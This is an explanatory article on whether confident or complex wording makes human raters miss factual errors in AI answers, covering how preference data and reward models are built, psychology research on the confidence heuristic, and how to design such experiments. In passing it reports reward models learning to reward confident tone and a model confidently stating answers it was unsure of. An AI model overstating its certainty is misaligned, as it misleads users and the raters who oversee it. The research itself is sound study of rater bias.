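# How assertive and complex wording affects raters' judgments of factually wrong AI answers

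## How people's judgments of answers become training data

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to the question "Which country has the most time zones?" The first is "Russia definitely has the most time zones. It has eleven, from Kaliningrad in the west to Kamchatka in the east." The second is "I think it may be France, which has perhaps twelve if you count its overseas territories." France is correct, but Russia does have eleven time zones, and this true detail makes the false claim look well founded. Checking would take a minute or two, and the rater has many more pairs to judge, so a hurried rater may choose the wrong answer.

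A rater is anyone a company or researcher pays or asks to judge a model's answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that raters miss more factual errors when an answer sounds assertive. Developers use such judgments to train models, which then learn whatever swayed the raters as well as what the raters meant to reward.

### Who the raters are

Hosking and colleagues recruited crowdworkers through Prolific, a site where people take short paid tasks for researchers. They required native English speakers with a perfect approval record from earlier tasks, but neither requirement tests whether a person can spot a factual mistake. Developers have also differed in how much they tell crowdworkers about what to look for. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind Claude, let its crowdworkers in 2022 decide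 for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

AI companies usually find contracted specialists through vendors, firms that recruit and manage raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of about 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia assembled with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge answers in languages other than English. The requirements were less strict for general questions, which make up nearly half of the collection.

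PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes how platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. These professionals can still be rushed or tired. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese news feature, reports Mercor's figure of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week and follows one of them, under the pseudonym Katya. Her first project disappeared without warning. When Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening, rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

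Ordinary users make up the rest. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. A visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the site names the models only after the visitor votes. By February 2026 the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes without paying anyone or requiring an account. Voters choose their own questions. Some will know the subject well, and others will have asked because they did not know the answer.

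### Scores, choices and error labels

Raters give their judgments in one of three forms. The first is a score, which rates a single answer on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues let one group of raters score overall quality by whatever criteria they thought important. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a sample scale on which 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and 2 means partly correct but confusing or incomplete. Such a scale combines accuracy and clarity in one number, so a 2 may reflect an error or only unclear writing.

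In a choice, a rater compares two answers to the same question. In Nvidia's collection, raters said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or that neither was valid, and explained why in one or two sentences. They could search the web to check claims but could not use a language model. Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgments that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those three still differed too much, and otherwise averaged them.

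Agreement was high, at 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa, which reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the filtering. Filtering of this kind removes careless and eccentric judgments, but not mistakes that most raters share. If all three raters prefer the confident answer about Russia, the pair passes the filter because they agree.

An error label records whether an answer has one particular kind of fault. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of raters check each answer for ten kinds, including repetition, refusal to answer, irrelevance, self-contradiction and factual error. Raters checking for factual error had to say whether the answer was factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a similar format in 2022, when it asked people whether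 answers broke particular rules, such as a rule against giving financial advice. Only a label for factual error directly records a rater's judgment of accuracy. Training usually uses scores and choices, and raters who give those must decide for themselves how much accuracy should count.

### From choices to a trained model

Records of scores and choices are preference data. Developers seldom have enough of them to judge every answer that a model produces during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It takes in a question with an answer and returns a single number. Lambert sets out the standard way to fit those numbers to people's choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, then

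P(a rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further answer 1 pulls ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1.

If 100 raters compare the answers about time zones and 75 choose Russia, the scores that best fit these choices put Russia ahead by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2.1 and 1.0 fit as well as 12.1 and 11.0. Training reaches such scores by adjusting the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons. With a gap of 1.1, each choice of Russia adds 0.29 to the total and each choice of France adds 1.39. The larger penalty for the minority's choices keeps the gap from growing without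 limit, but the false answer still gets the higher score.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert notes more generally that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative shown without being correct, and that both may be wrong. The data also omit raters' reasons, so a rater who picked Russia from a vague memory of its size and one who picked it for the word "definitely" leave identical records.

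Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model that can already follow instructions. The language model writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The process then repeats. The reward model scores these answers in place of the raters, who have not seen them. If it has learned to associate confident wording with approval, it will reward confident wording on every subject. It can also exaggerate a bias that was slight in the raters' own choices.

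### Assertive wording and complex wording

Assertiveness is how confidently an answer presents its claims, whether or not they are true. It rises with boosters, words such as "definitely" or "clearly" that strengthen commitment to a claim, and falls with hedges, such as "perhaps" or "I think", that weaken it. A plain statement has neither. Complexity is how difficult the language is, through long words, long sentences or technical terms. The same fact can appear in all of these forms:

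| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | France has twelve time zones. |
| With a hedge | France has perhaps twelve time zones. |
| With a booster | France definitely has twelve time zones. |
| Low complexity | France has twelve time zones, as it owns land all over the world. |
| High complexity | The geographical dispersion of its overseas territories obliges the French Republic to observe twelve distinct offsets from Coordinated Universal Time. |

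The two rows on complexity contain no hedges or boosters, so complexity and assertiveness can vary separately, even if expert prose and confident prose often go together in practice. An answer can also sound confident without boosters. The answer about Russia would still be an unqualified claim without the word "definitely".

Researchers can vary an answer's assertiveness or complexity by changing a single word or the whole answer. Hosking and colleagues changed whole answers. To vary assertiveness, they told models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. To vary complexity, they told models to use either simple words, as if talking to a child, or long words and technical terms, as an expert would. Instructions this broad, unlike adding a single "perhaps", can change an answer's claims as well as its wording.

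### True, good, and sure of itself

A person reading an answer can easily confuse whether it is true, whether it is good, and whether its author sounds sure. Whether it is true depends on the world, in this case on how many time zones France and Russia observe. Whether it is good also depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants a short reply for a quiz and someone who wants to understand why the answer is disputed could reasonably rank the same two true answers differently. Readers can judge how sure the author sounds from the wording alone, so a person who knows nothing of geography can tell that the Russian answer sounds surer than the French one.

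Some tasks have no factually correct answer. Lambert contrasts judging which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. Preference data suit the poems because which one readers prefer is close to what the developer wants to know. For the question about the president, readers' preferences are at best a rough guide to accuracy. A single preference dataset may contain both kinds of task, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats them the same way.

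Raters may differ on what makes an answer good. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Drawing on decades of survey research, they also argue that people often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever features stand out. Raters can notice tone immediately, but a wrong figure stands out only if they know the right one. Tone could therefore plausibly shape their preferences, though Ghafouri and colleagues did not test assertive wording.

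Asking raters about truth separately does not fully prevent their other judgments from affecting how they judge it. Hosking and colleagues showed raters pairs in which one answer came from the same model but was written for a different question. Raters correctly gave these mismatched answers low marks for relevance. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, although there was no reason to expect more false statements in them and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. Apparently, the raters' low opinion of the answers overall influenced whether they labelled them factually wrong.

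Writers on the subject also confuse confidence with fluency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias" among the common faults of preference data, but its example is a fluent wrong answer that raters prefer. An answer can be fluent without sounding sure, as in "I think it may be France." Sounding sure also differs from having grounds to be sure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

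### Where human judgments are still in use

Programs now do much of the judging where answers can be checked automatically. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and in programming, it can run the code. Developers train models directly on the results, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They can also use the results to build preference data without raters, recording a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Most professional work can't be checked this way. 科技迷M observes that there is no objective check for whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good.

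AI judges, language models that score or compare other models' answers, do part of the remaining work at a far lower price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Models have largely replaced people in writing example answers for training. They also do much of the scoring in evaluations, although people still have to supply the benchmarks and their correct answers. For preference data, Lambert reports that academic studies find AI judgments work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

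Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. This may understate the bias in how people respond to wording. Collecting more judgments of the same answers averages out noise, but if most raters favour confident answers, it only measures that shared bias more precisely.

Some human work has moved from judging answers to describing what a good answer looks like. In Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and rubrics, which are detailed lists of what an ideal answer must contain. An AI judge can then check new answers against each item in a rubric instead of making one vague judgment of overall quality. Models now write many rubrics too.

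The companies' documents confirm that people remain involved. Anthropic's July 2026 system card says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, users' interactions with its products, and material that vendors and experienced professionals created. It does not say how much of each went into the model or how much of the data consists of preferences.

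Evaluators still use public votes to rank models. The French site publishes a weekly leaderboard, which it calculates by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to whole models instead of single answers. Termignon and colleagues caution that a model's rank depends on who chooses to vote and what they ask, and that it reflects what users prefer rather than how well the model performs a given task.

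## Why confident or difficult wording can pass for accuracy

Raters who cannot tell which answer is right may choose the one that sounds more confident. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb that takes a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. It saves the work of settling a question properly but is sometimes wrong. Most of the older evidence concerns financial advisers and courtroom witnesses, but it should carry over to written answers fairly well because people convey confidence mainly through words. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford and colleagues, 2018), the heuristic worked much the same way whether pairs of people discussed a problem by computer or face to face.

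Difficult wording is a less settled matter. There are sound reasons to expect readers to distrust it and sound reasons to expect the opposite.

### Two advisers with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, named the heuristic after three experiments with college students. The students saw two fictional financial advisers estimate the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. Both advisers leaned the same way on every stock and were right about 18 of them, but one was overconfident, giving a stock an 80% chance of rising, for example, when the moderate adviser gave it 65%. The students also saw how the stocks performed, so they could have noticed that the two records were identical. Even so, two thirds would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident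 financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also raised students' estimates of how many stocks the adviser had called correctly.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out a weakness in this design. Whenever a stock rose, the adviser who had said 80% looked better than the one who had said 65%. Both were right three times in four, so a student judging stock by stock would usually find the overconfident adviser better, and could prefer that adviser without relying on any rule about confidence. This explains the preference well, but it explains less well why students thought the overconfident adviser had picked the right direction more often.

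A later experiment by Løhre and colleagues (2024) favours the confidence heuristic, though the effect is small. With 1,018 participants, they repeated a restaurant-recommendation experiment by Karmarkar and Tormala, who had reported in 2010 that experts persuade people better by admitting doubt. FORRT, a public record of replications, lists the attempt in its entry on *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* as a failure to replicate the original claim. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. For non-experts the difference was 0.10, too small to rule out chance.

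Advisers can express some kinds of uncertainty without losing credibility. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes experiments by Gaertig and Simmons (2018) that distinguished advisers who said they were unsure from advisers who gave uncertain forecasts. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. In a direct choice, most preferred the adviser who gave a range or probability. However, they disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) also cite a contrary finding on ranges, that people more often choose advisers who give more precise estimates.

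Evidence is also mixed on whether careful thinkers resist the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

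### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Confidence can also backfire when a speaker is shown to have made a mistake. In the second of two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), summarized in The Psychologist, students judged a confident witness and an unconfident one who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. The students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident witness more credible.

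Tenney and colleagues explain the reversal by calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. In a second paper, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) argue that listeners presume speakers are well calibrated until they get evidence of a speaker's actual calibration. Until then, this presumption and the confidence heuristic lead to the same judgment.

Sah and colleagues replicated the reversal with a different task and prizes for accuracy. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who averaged either 95% or 30% confidence and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. After each of those five, participants learned the true weight. At the end they rated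 their adviser's credibility:

| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate adviser and hurt the inaccurate one. How far participants moved their own estimates depended on the adviser's accuracy, and confidence had no reliable effect on it. By analogy, confident wording helps hide an error only when the rater doesn't notice it. A rater who notices that Russia is the wrong answer may mark it down further for "definitely".

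### When confidence is evidence

Believing confident speakers is reasonable if they sound sure more often when they are right. Bayes' rule shows by how much a listener's belief should change:

odds that the answer is right, given that it sounds sure = odds beforehand × P(sounds sure | right) / P(sounds sure | wrong)

The odds that an answer is right are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a speaker sounds sure in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Because 80% is twice 40%, a sure tone doubles the odds. If half of the speaker's answers are right, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of two thirds. An unsure tone accompanies 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so it cuts the odds to a third and the probability from 50% to 25%.

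If a speaker sounds sure equally often when right and when wrong, a listener can't use confidence to judge whether an answer is correct. If the speaker sounds sure more often when wrong, the listener should trust a confident answer less than a hesitant one.

When people solve a problem together, their confidence can be a good sign of how strong their evidence is. In experiments by Pulford and colleagues, pair members with strong evidence spoke first on almost three times as many trials as those with weak evidence. But outside influence can make confidence uninformative. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police investigator might show a witness a line-up made up only of suspects, then tell the hesitant witness that the choice was clearly correct. The witness sounds more confident from then on, so the jury hears a confident identification that is no more accurate than the hesitant one.

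Some speakers sound surer than others about everything. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), if two speakers are equally accurate, a rational listener would not favor the one who sounds surer on average, and would correct for that difference when comparing how sure each is on a given question. A rater who sees a single answer from an unnamed model cannot make that correction, because one answer does not show how confident the model usually sounds.

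Seeing more answers would not be enough either. Suppose a model is right half the time and 60 of every 100 answers sound sure. Very different models fit that description:

| Right answers that sound sure | Wrong answers that sound sure | Sure answers per 100 | Of those, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 60 | 40 |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 80% | 60 | 20 |

Confidence suggests that an answer is right in the first case, tells the rater nothing in the second, and suggests that the answer is wrong in the third. In all three cases the rater sees 60 confident answers per 100, so a rater who never learns which answers were right could not tell the cases apart even after a year. Raters do recognize some errors unaided, but they do so on subjects they know, where they least need to rely on tone.

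### What a check costs

Sah and colleagues ran a second experiment with 377 people, some of whom got no feedback on their adviser. These participants rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate, at 3.2, while participants with free feedback rated them 4.8 and 2.0 respectively. Without feedback, people moved their estimates an average of 93% of the way to a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way to an unconfident one's, and the adviser's real accuracy made no reliable difference. Their credibility ratings differed less, averaging 3.54 for confident advisers and 3.20 for unconfident ones. A survey that only asks people how much they trust a source may therefore understate how much its confidence sways them.

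Most raters fall between these two groups because they could check a claim, but doing so would take time. Another group in the same experiment could buy feedback on their adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph, when an accurate estimate earned at most two. Confidence discouraged people from buying this feedback, which would have exposed a wrong adviser. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. The adviser's actual accuracy did not affect how often people bought feedback.

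Participants who bought no feedback moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% towards an unconfident one. Among those who bought it, the adviser's confidence made no difference. Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Raters notice tone as they read, but checking facts takes extra time. If judging a pair takes one minute and checking it takes two more, a rater who checks everything finishes a third as many pairs. Judging calibration also takes effort, because it requires tracking how sure a speaker was and how often the speaker was right. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredit poorly calibrated speakers but children of five and six do not, although they already use confidence and accuracy separately.

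Raters who know the subject can check an answer with less effort, sometimes none. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants had no information about other people's accuracy. Others' confidence influenced participants most when they were unsure of their own estimates. Confident wording should therefore influence raters most when they work outside their own field.

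### Long words and the ease of reading

Difficult wording also reduces processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as true more often when it is easier to process, even if it is easier only because it is more legible. One explanation is that when people find it hard to tell whether a claim is true, they judge it by how easy it was to read. On this account, long words and tangled sentences should make a text less believable.

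Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, gives reasons to expect difficult wording to impress readers. People with larger vocabularies tend to be more intelligent. Readers usually assume that a writer is being as clear as possible, so they may take a hard text as a sign of hard ideas. Those who have struggled through it may also want to believe that it was worth the effort. In Oppenheimer's survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent.

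Oppenheimer's experiments suggest that using longer words to impress readers fails. In the first, 71 students read an excerpt from an application for graduate study in English, decided whether to admit the writer and said how sure they were. Oppenheimer left some excerpts unchanged, and in others he replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 to 7, admission scores fell from 0.67 for the originals to −0.17 when a third of these words were replaced and −2.1 when all of them were.

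Clumsy synonyms could have spoiled the essays for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so Oppenheimer also tested the reverse. He used the same mechanical method to replace the many long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones, and readers' ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. Readers also rated Descartes as more intelligent when they read a simple translation of a passage rather than a complex one, whether or not they knew he wrote it.

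Two further experiments kept the words the same and made the print harder to read. An awkward font lowered ratings of the author's intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04, but faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner raised them from 4.0 to 5.0. Oppenheimer argues that readers could see why the faint print was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. If he is right, warning raters about difficult language could lead them to rate answers that use it too highly.

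The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The samples were small, with only 27 students in the toner experiment. Oppenheimer reports that the difference between the three versions of the application essays is significant at the 5% level, but his test statistic (F = 2.46, with 2 and 70 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.09. A separate correlation between complexity and admission scores is significant at that level. The font result is significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

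Direct replications are hard to find. FORRT's *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal* reports that a related finding by Alter and Oppenheimer, that fluency changes how distant things seem, did not replicate. Oppenheimer's participants judged writers rather than the truth of claims. He studied needless complexity among well-educated readers, and noted that experts might read jargon easily and distrust a text without it.

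### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known evidence that technical wording impresses people comes from Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), who studied explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Half of each kind also included neuroscience that explained nothing further. For example, if the finding is that people remember the first items on a list best, a bad explanation would be that early items are easier to remember. The version with neuroscience might be that scans show memory circuits in the brain respond better to early items, which sounds like a discovery but is just as circular.

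*Idea Technology and Ideology* recounts that non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, and that the gain was largest for bad explanations. Experts thought the neuroscience made good explanations worse.

Writers disagree about whether this finding replicates, partly because some have combined claims about neuroscience explanations with claims about brain images. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, considered the two together and described most replication attempts as unsuccessful. In their own experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed and faulted it when it did not. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the claim that brain images are especially persuasive, but noted that Weisberg and colleagues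 had not studied images.

The finding about text has held up better. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) lists one successful exact replication and two more with new materials. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) again found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The broader claim that people like any irrelevant detail from a more basic science failed in a student replication recorded in FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That replication also failed to show that people prefer good explanations to bad ones, so it may have been a poor test of either.

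Difficulty is probably not what impresses people here, though. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins also compared neuroscience jargon with plain mentions of the brain, and the plain mentions made explanations more appealing too. Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people prefer longer explanations. The experiments show that irrelevant scientific content can make a weak explanation more appealing, but not that harder words make the same content more convincing.

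### What to expect from raters

Assertive wording should lead raters who cannot easily check an answer to accept more errors. It should also lead them to flag fewer correct answers as wrong, since people without feedback in the experiment by Sah and colleagues trusted confident advisers more whether those advisers were right or wrong. The effect should shrink as raters know more or check more, and it may reverse once they find an error. Hedges that express a speaker's doubt, such as "I'm not sure", should lower trust more than a numerical range does.

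For complex wording the prediction depends on how raters respond to difficulty:

| Rater's response to complex wording | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Takes difficulty as a sign of a poor answer | Fewer | More |
| Takes technical language as a sign of expertise | More | Fewer |
| Cannot follow the claim and lets it pass | More | Fewer |

Raters can also miss an error without trusting the answer. A reader who gives up halfway through a sentence about offsets from Coordinated Universal Time may never reach the wrong number in it. Another reader who is just as confused might flag the answer to be safe. How raters respond probably depends on their expertise and on whether the hard words seem necessary. An experiment could therefore find no overall effect of complexity because difficult wording impressed some raters and made others suspicious.

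## How to test whether wording changes raters' judgments of accuracy

To find out whether wording affects raters, a researcher shows people the same claims in different words and compares how often they find fault. Each question needs correct answers as well as wrong ones:

| | Hedged | With a booster |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Russia perhaps has the most time zones. | Russia definitely has the most time zones. |
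| Correct | France perhaps has the most time zones. | France definitely has the most time zones. |

The missed-error rate is the share of wrong answers in which raters flag no error. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers in which raters flag an error. Without the correct answers, a researcher could not tell whether confident wording hides errors or makes raters less willing to flag anything. A test of complexity has the same layout, with simple and difficult versions as the columns.

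Models' tone is related to their accuracy, so a test that sorts existing model answers by tone would be easier to run but could confuse the effects of the two. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. If raters flagged more of the hedged answers, they might only be noticing that more of those answers were wrong.

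### Step 1: Vary the wording and hold the facts fixed

The quickest way to vary the wording is to instruct a model to answer in different styles, as Hosking and colleagues did. Because the model writes a new answer for each style, the versions can also differ in their claims, length and number of errors. In that experiment, the cautious instruction also made models refuse more requests. Researchers who use this method should list the claims in each version and discard pairs whose claims differ.

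Substituting single words is much less likely to change the claims. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) put hedges or boosters into finished explanations of moral judgments about pictures. They checked the result by counting the hedges and boosters in each version and comparing lengths, which differed by an average of only 1.5 tokens (the word fragments that models process). These checks don't measure whether the text still sounds natural, and an answer with "definitely" in every sentence may put readers off for reasons unrelated to confidence.

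Substitution works less well for complexity because few long words mean exactly the same as short ones. Oppenheimer's thesaurus method produced clumsy essays for this reason. Having a model rewrite the whole answer gives smoother text, but models also make changes nobody asked for. For example, they usually correct typing errors. Raters who compare the original with the rewrite are then responding to better spelling as well as to the new wording.

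Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this problem by rewriting twice. A model first rewrites a confident answer to sound hesitant, then rewrites the result to sound confident again. The researcher compares the two rewrites and sets the original aside:

effect of confidence = R(confident rewrite of the hesitant rewrite) − R(hesitant rewrite of the original)

R is a score. Reber and colleagues devised the method to study reward models, so they used a reward model's score, but in a survey R could be the share of raters who flag an error. The researcher averages the difference in R over many answers. For answers that were hesitant to begin with, the researcher does the rewrites in the opposite order.

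Reber and colleagues ran one test on a feature that should not affect a film review's score, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them. One original scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, so from that rewrite alone, an opening vowel seems to lower the score by two points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so the two-point difference must have come from correcting the typing errors. As the researchers added more typing errors, estimates of the vowel's effect based on a single rewrite moved further from zero, while estimates that compared the two rewrites stayed close to it.

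Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel out under two assumptions. The first is that side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This may be false for complexity, since a model may add technical detail when making an answer more complex and drop detail when making it simpler. The second is that a side effect adds the same amount to the score whatever the wording. This would be false if good grammar made confident answers more believable but not hesitant ones.

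In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to prepare pairs of answers for human judges, including pairs that differed in jargon. One of their sample pairs shows how hard it is to change the wording without changing the claims. The plain version reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The jargon version adds that exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis" (the breakdown of fat in fat cells), a mechanism the plain version doesn't mention.

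Rewriting an answer to change its complexity can also change its assertiveness. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and to simplify sentences from radiology reports for patients. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed how certain the findings sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and simplifying did so in 12.5% to 26.8%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Changing the prompts reduced these shifts but didn't eliminate them. Researchers who use such rewrites without checking whether assertiveness changed could mistake an effect of assertiveness for one of complexity.

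The best way to check the rewording is to show a separate group of people both versions, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which sounds more certain and which is harder to read. The versions should differ in only one of these qualities. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare the certainty of paired texts, agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A handful of people is therefore too few to confirm that a subtle change worked.

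### Step 2: Obtain reference labels

Researchers check raters' judgments against reference labels, which record whether each answer is accurate. They have the most control over these labels when they plant the errors themselves. To do this, they take an answer known to be correct, change one fact, and make the same change in every version. Planting the error after any rewriting is safer, because a model that corrects spelling without being asked may also correct a false date.

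Park and colleagues planted three kinds of error in explanations: a missing step, a contradiction and an invented detail. A model checked each altered explanation for the intended error and for any others. Two people then reviewed a sample of 120 explanations. They confirmed the intended error in 95.8% and found an unintended one in 3.3%.

Planted errors should be ones that some raters catch and others miss. If nearly everyone catches an error, or nearly everyone misses it, wording can make little difference. Detection varied by type of error in the same experiment, where participants flagged an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and only 39% of those with a missing step. A small pilot can identify suitable errors before the main experiment.

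Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Questions with known answers avoid this problem because the researcher can use models' own mistakes, such as naming Russia instead of France. However, the label then covers only the final answer. A response that correctly names France might give a wrong figure for one of its territories, and a rater who caught that mistake would count as raising a false alarm.

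Long answers to open questions usually need experts to check them for errors. The experts should not know which condition an answer belongs to, but the wording may reveal it even if the researcher doesn't. If confident wording leads experts to overlook errors, the researcher will record those answers as error-free, treat raters who missed the same errors as correct, and underestimate the effect of wording. Giving experts the answer's claims as a list of plain statements avoids this. Hosking and colleagues labeled the errors themselves and acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

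Hedges also make accuracy harder to judge, whatever the source of the labels. "Russia perhaps has the most time zones" is arguably not false, since it allows that Russia might not. Some raters may therefore rate it as accurate even though they noticed that the underlying claim is wrong. To prevent this, raters and experts should both be told to judge the claim as if the hedge were absent.

### Step 3: Choose the question

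The choice of question determines which effects of wording the experiment can detect:

| Question to the rater | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Does this answer contain a factual error? | Missed errors and false alarms | How many errors people notice when nobody asks about them |
| How likely is this answer to be true? | Small changes in belief | Whether the rater would mark the answer as wrong |
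| Which of these answers is better? | The likely effect on preference data | Whether the rater noticed an error |
| Will you use this answer or check it first? | Reliance, which is acting on a model's answer instead of checking it or looking elsewhere | Whether people who used the answer believed it or only wanted to save time |

Asking raters about errors prompts them to look for errors. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* describes experiments in which a warning about possible deception weakened, but did not remove, people's tendency to believe what they heard. Raters asked about errors are probably more suspicious than raters who only score overall quality, so a survey that asks about errors may understate how many errors raters miss in ordinary preference data.

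People also report errors when they merely disagree with a conclusion. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, each explanation ended in a moral verdict. When an explanation had no planted error, 27% of participants reported an error if the verdict contradicted the reference label, compared with 4% if it matched. Asking raters to mark the false sentence would help distinguish those who found the planted error from those who only disagreed with the conclusion.

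Truth ratings on a scale give more detail than yes-or-no answers, but the researcher needs a cut-off to turn them into hits and false alarms. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* counted a rating of six to ten as a judgment that the headline was real. Moving the cut-off changes both rates, so it is best to choose it before seeing the data.

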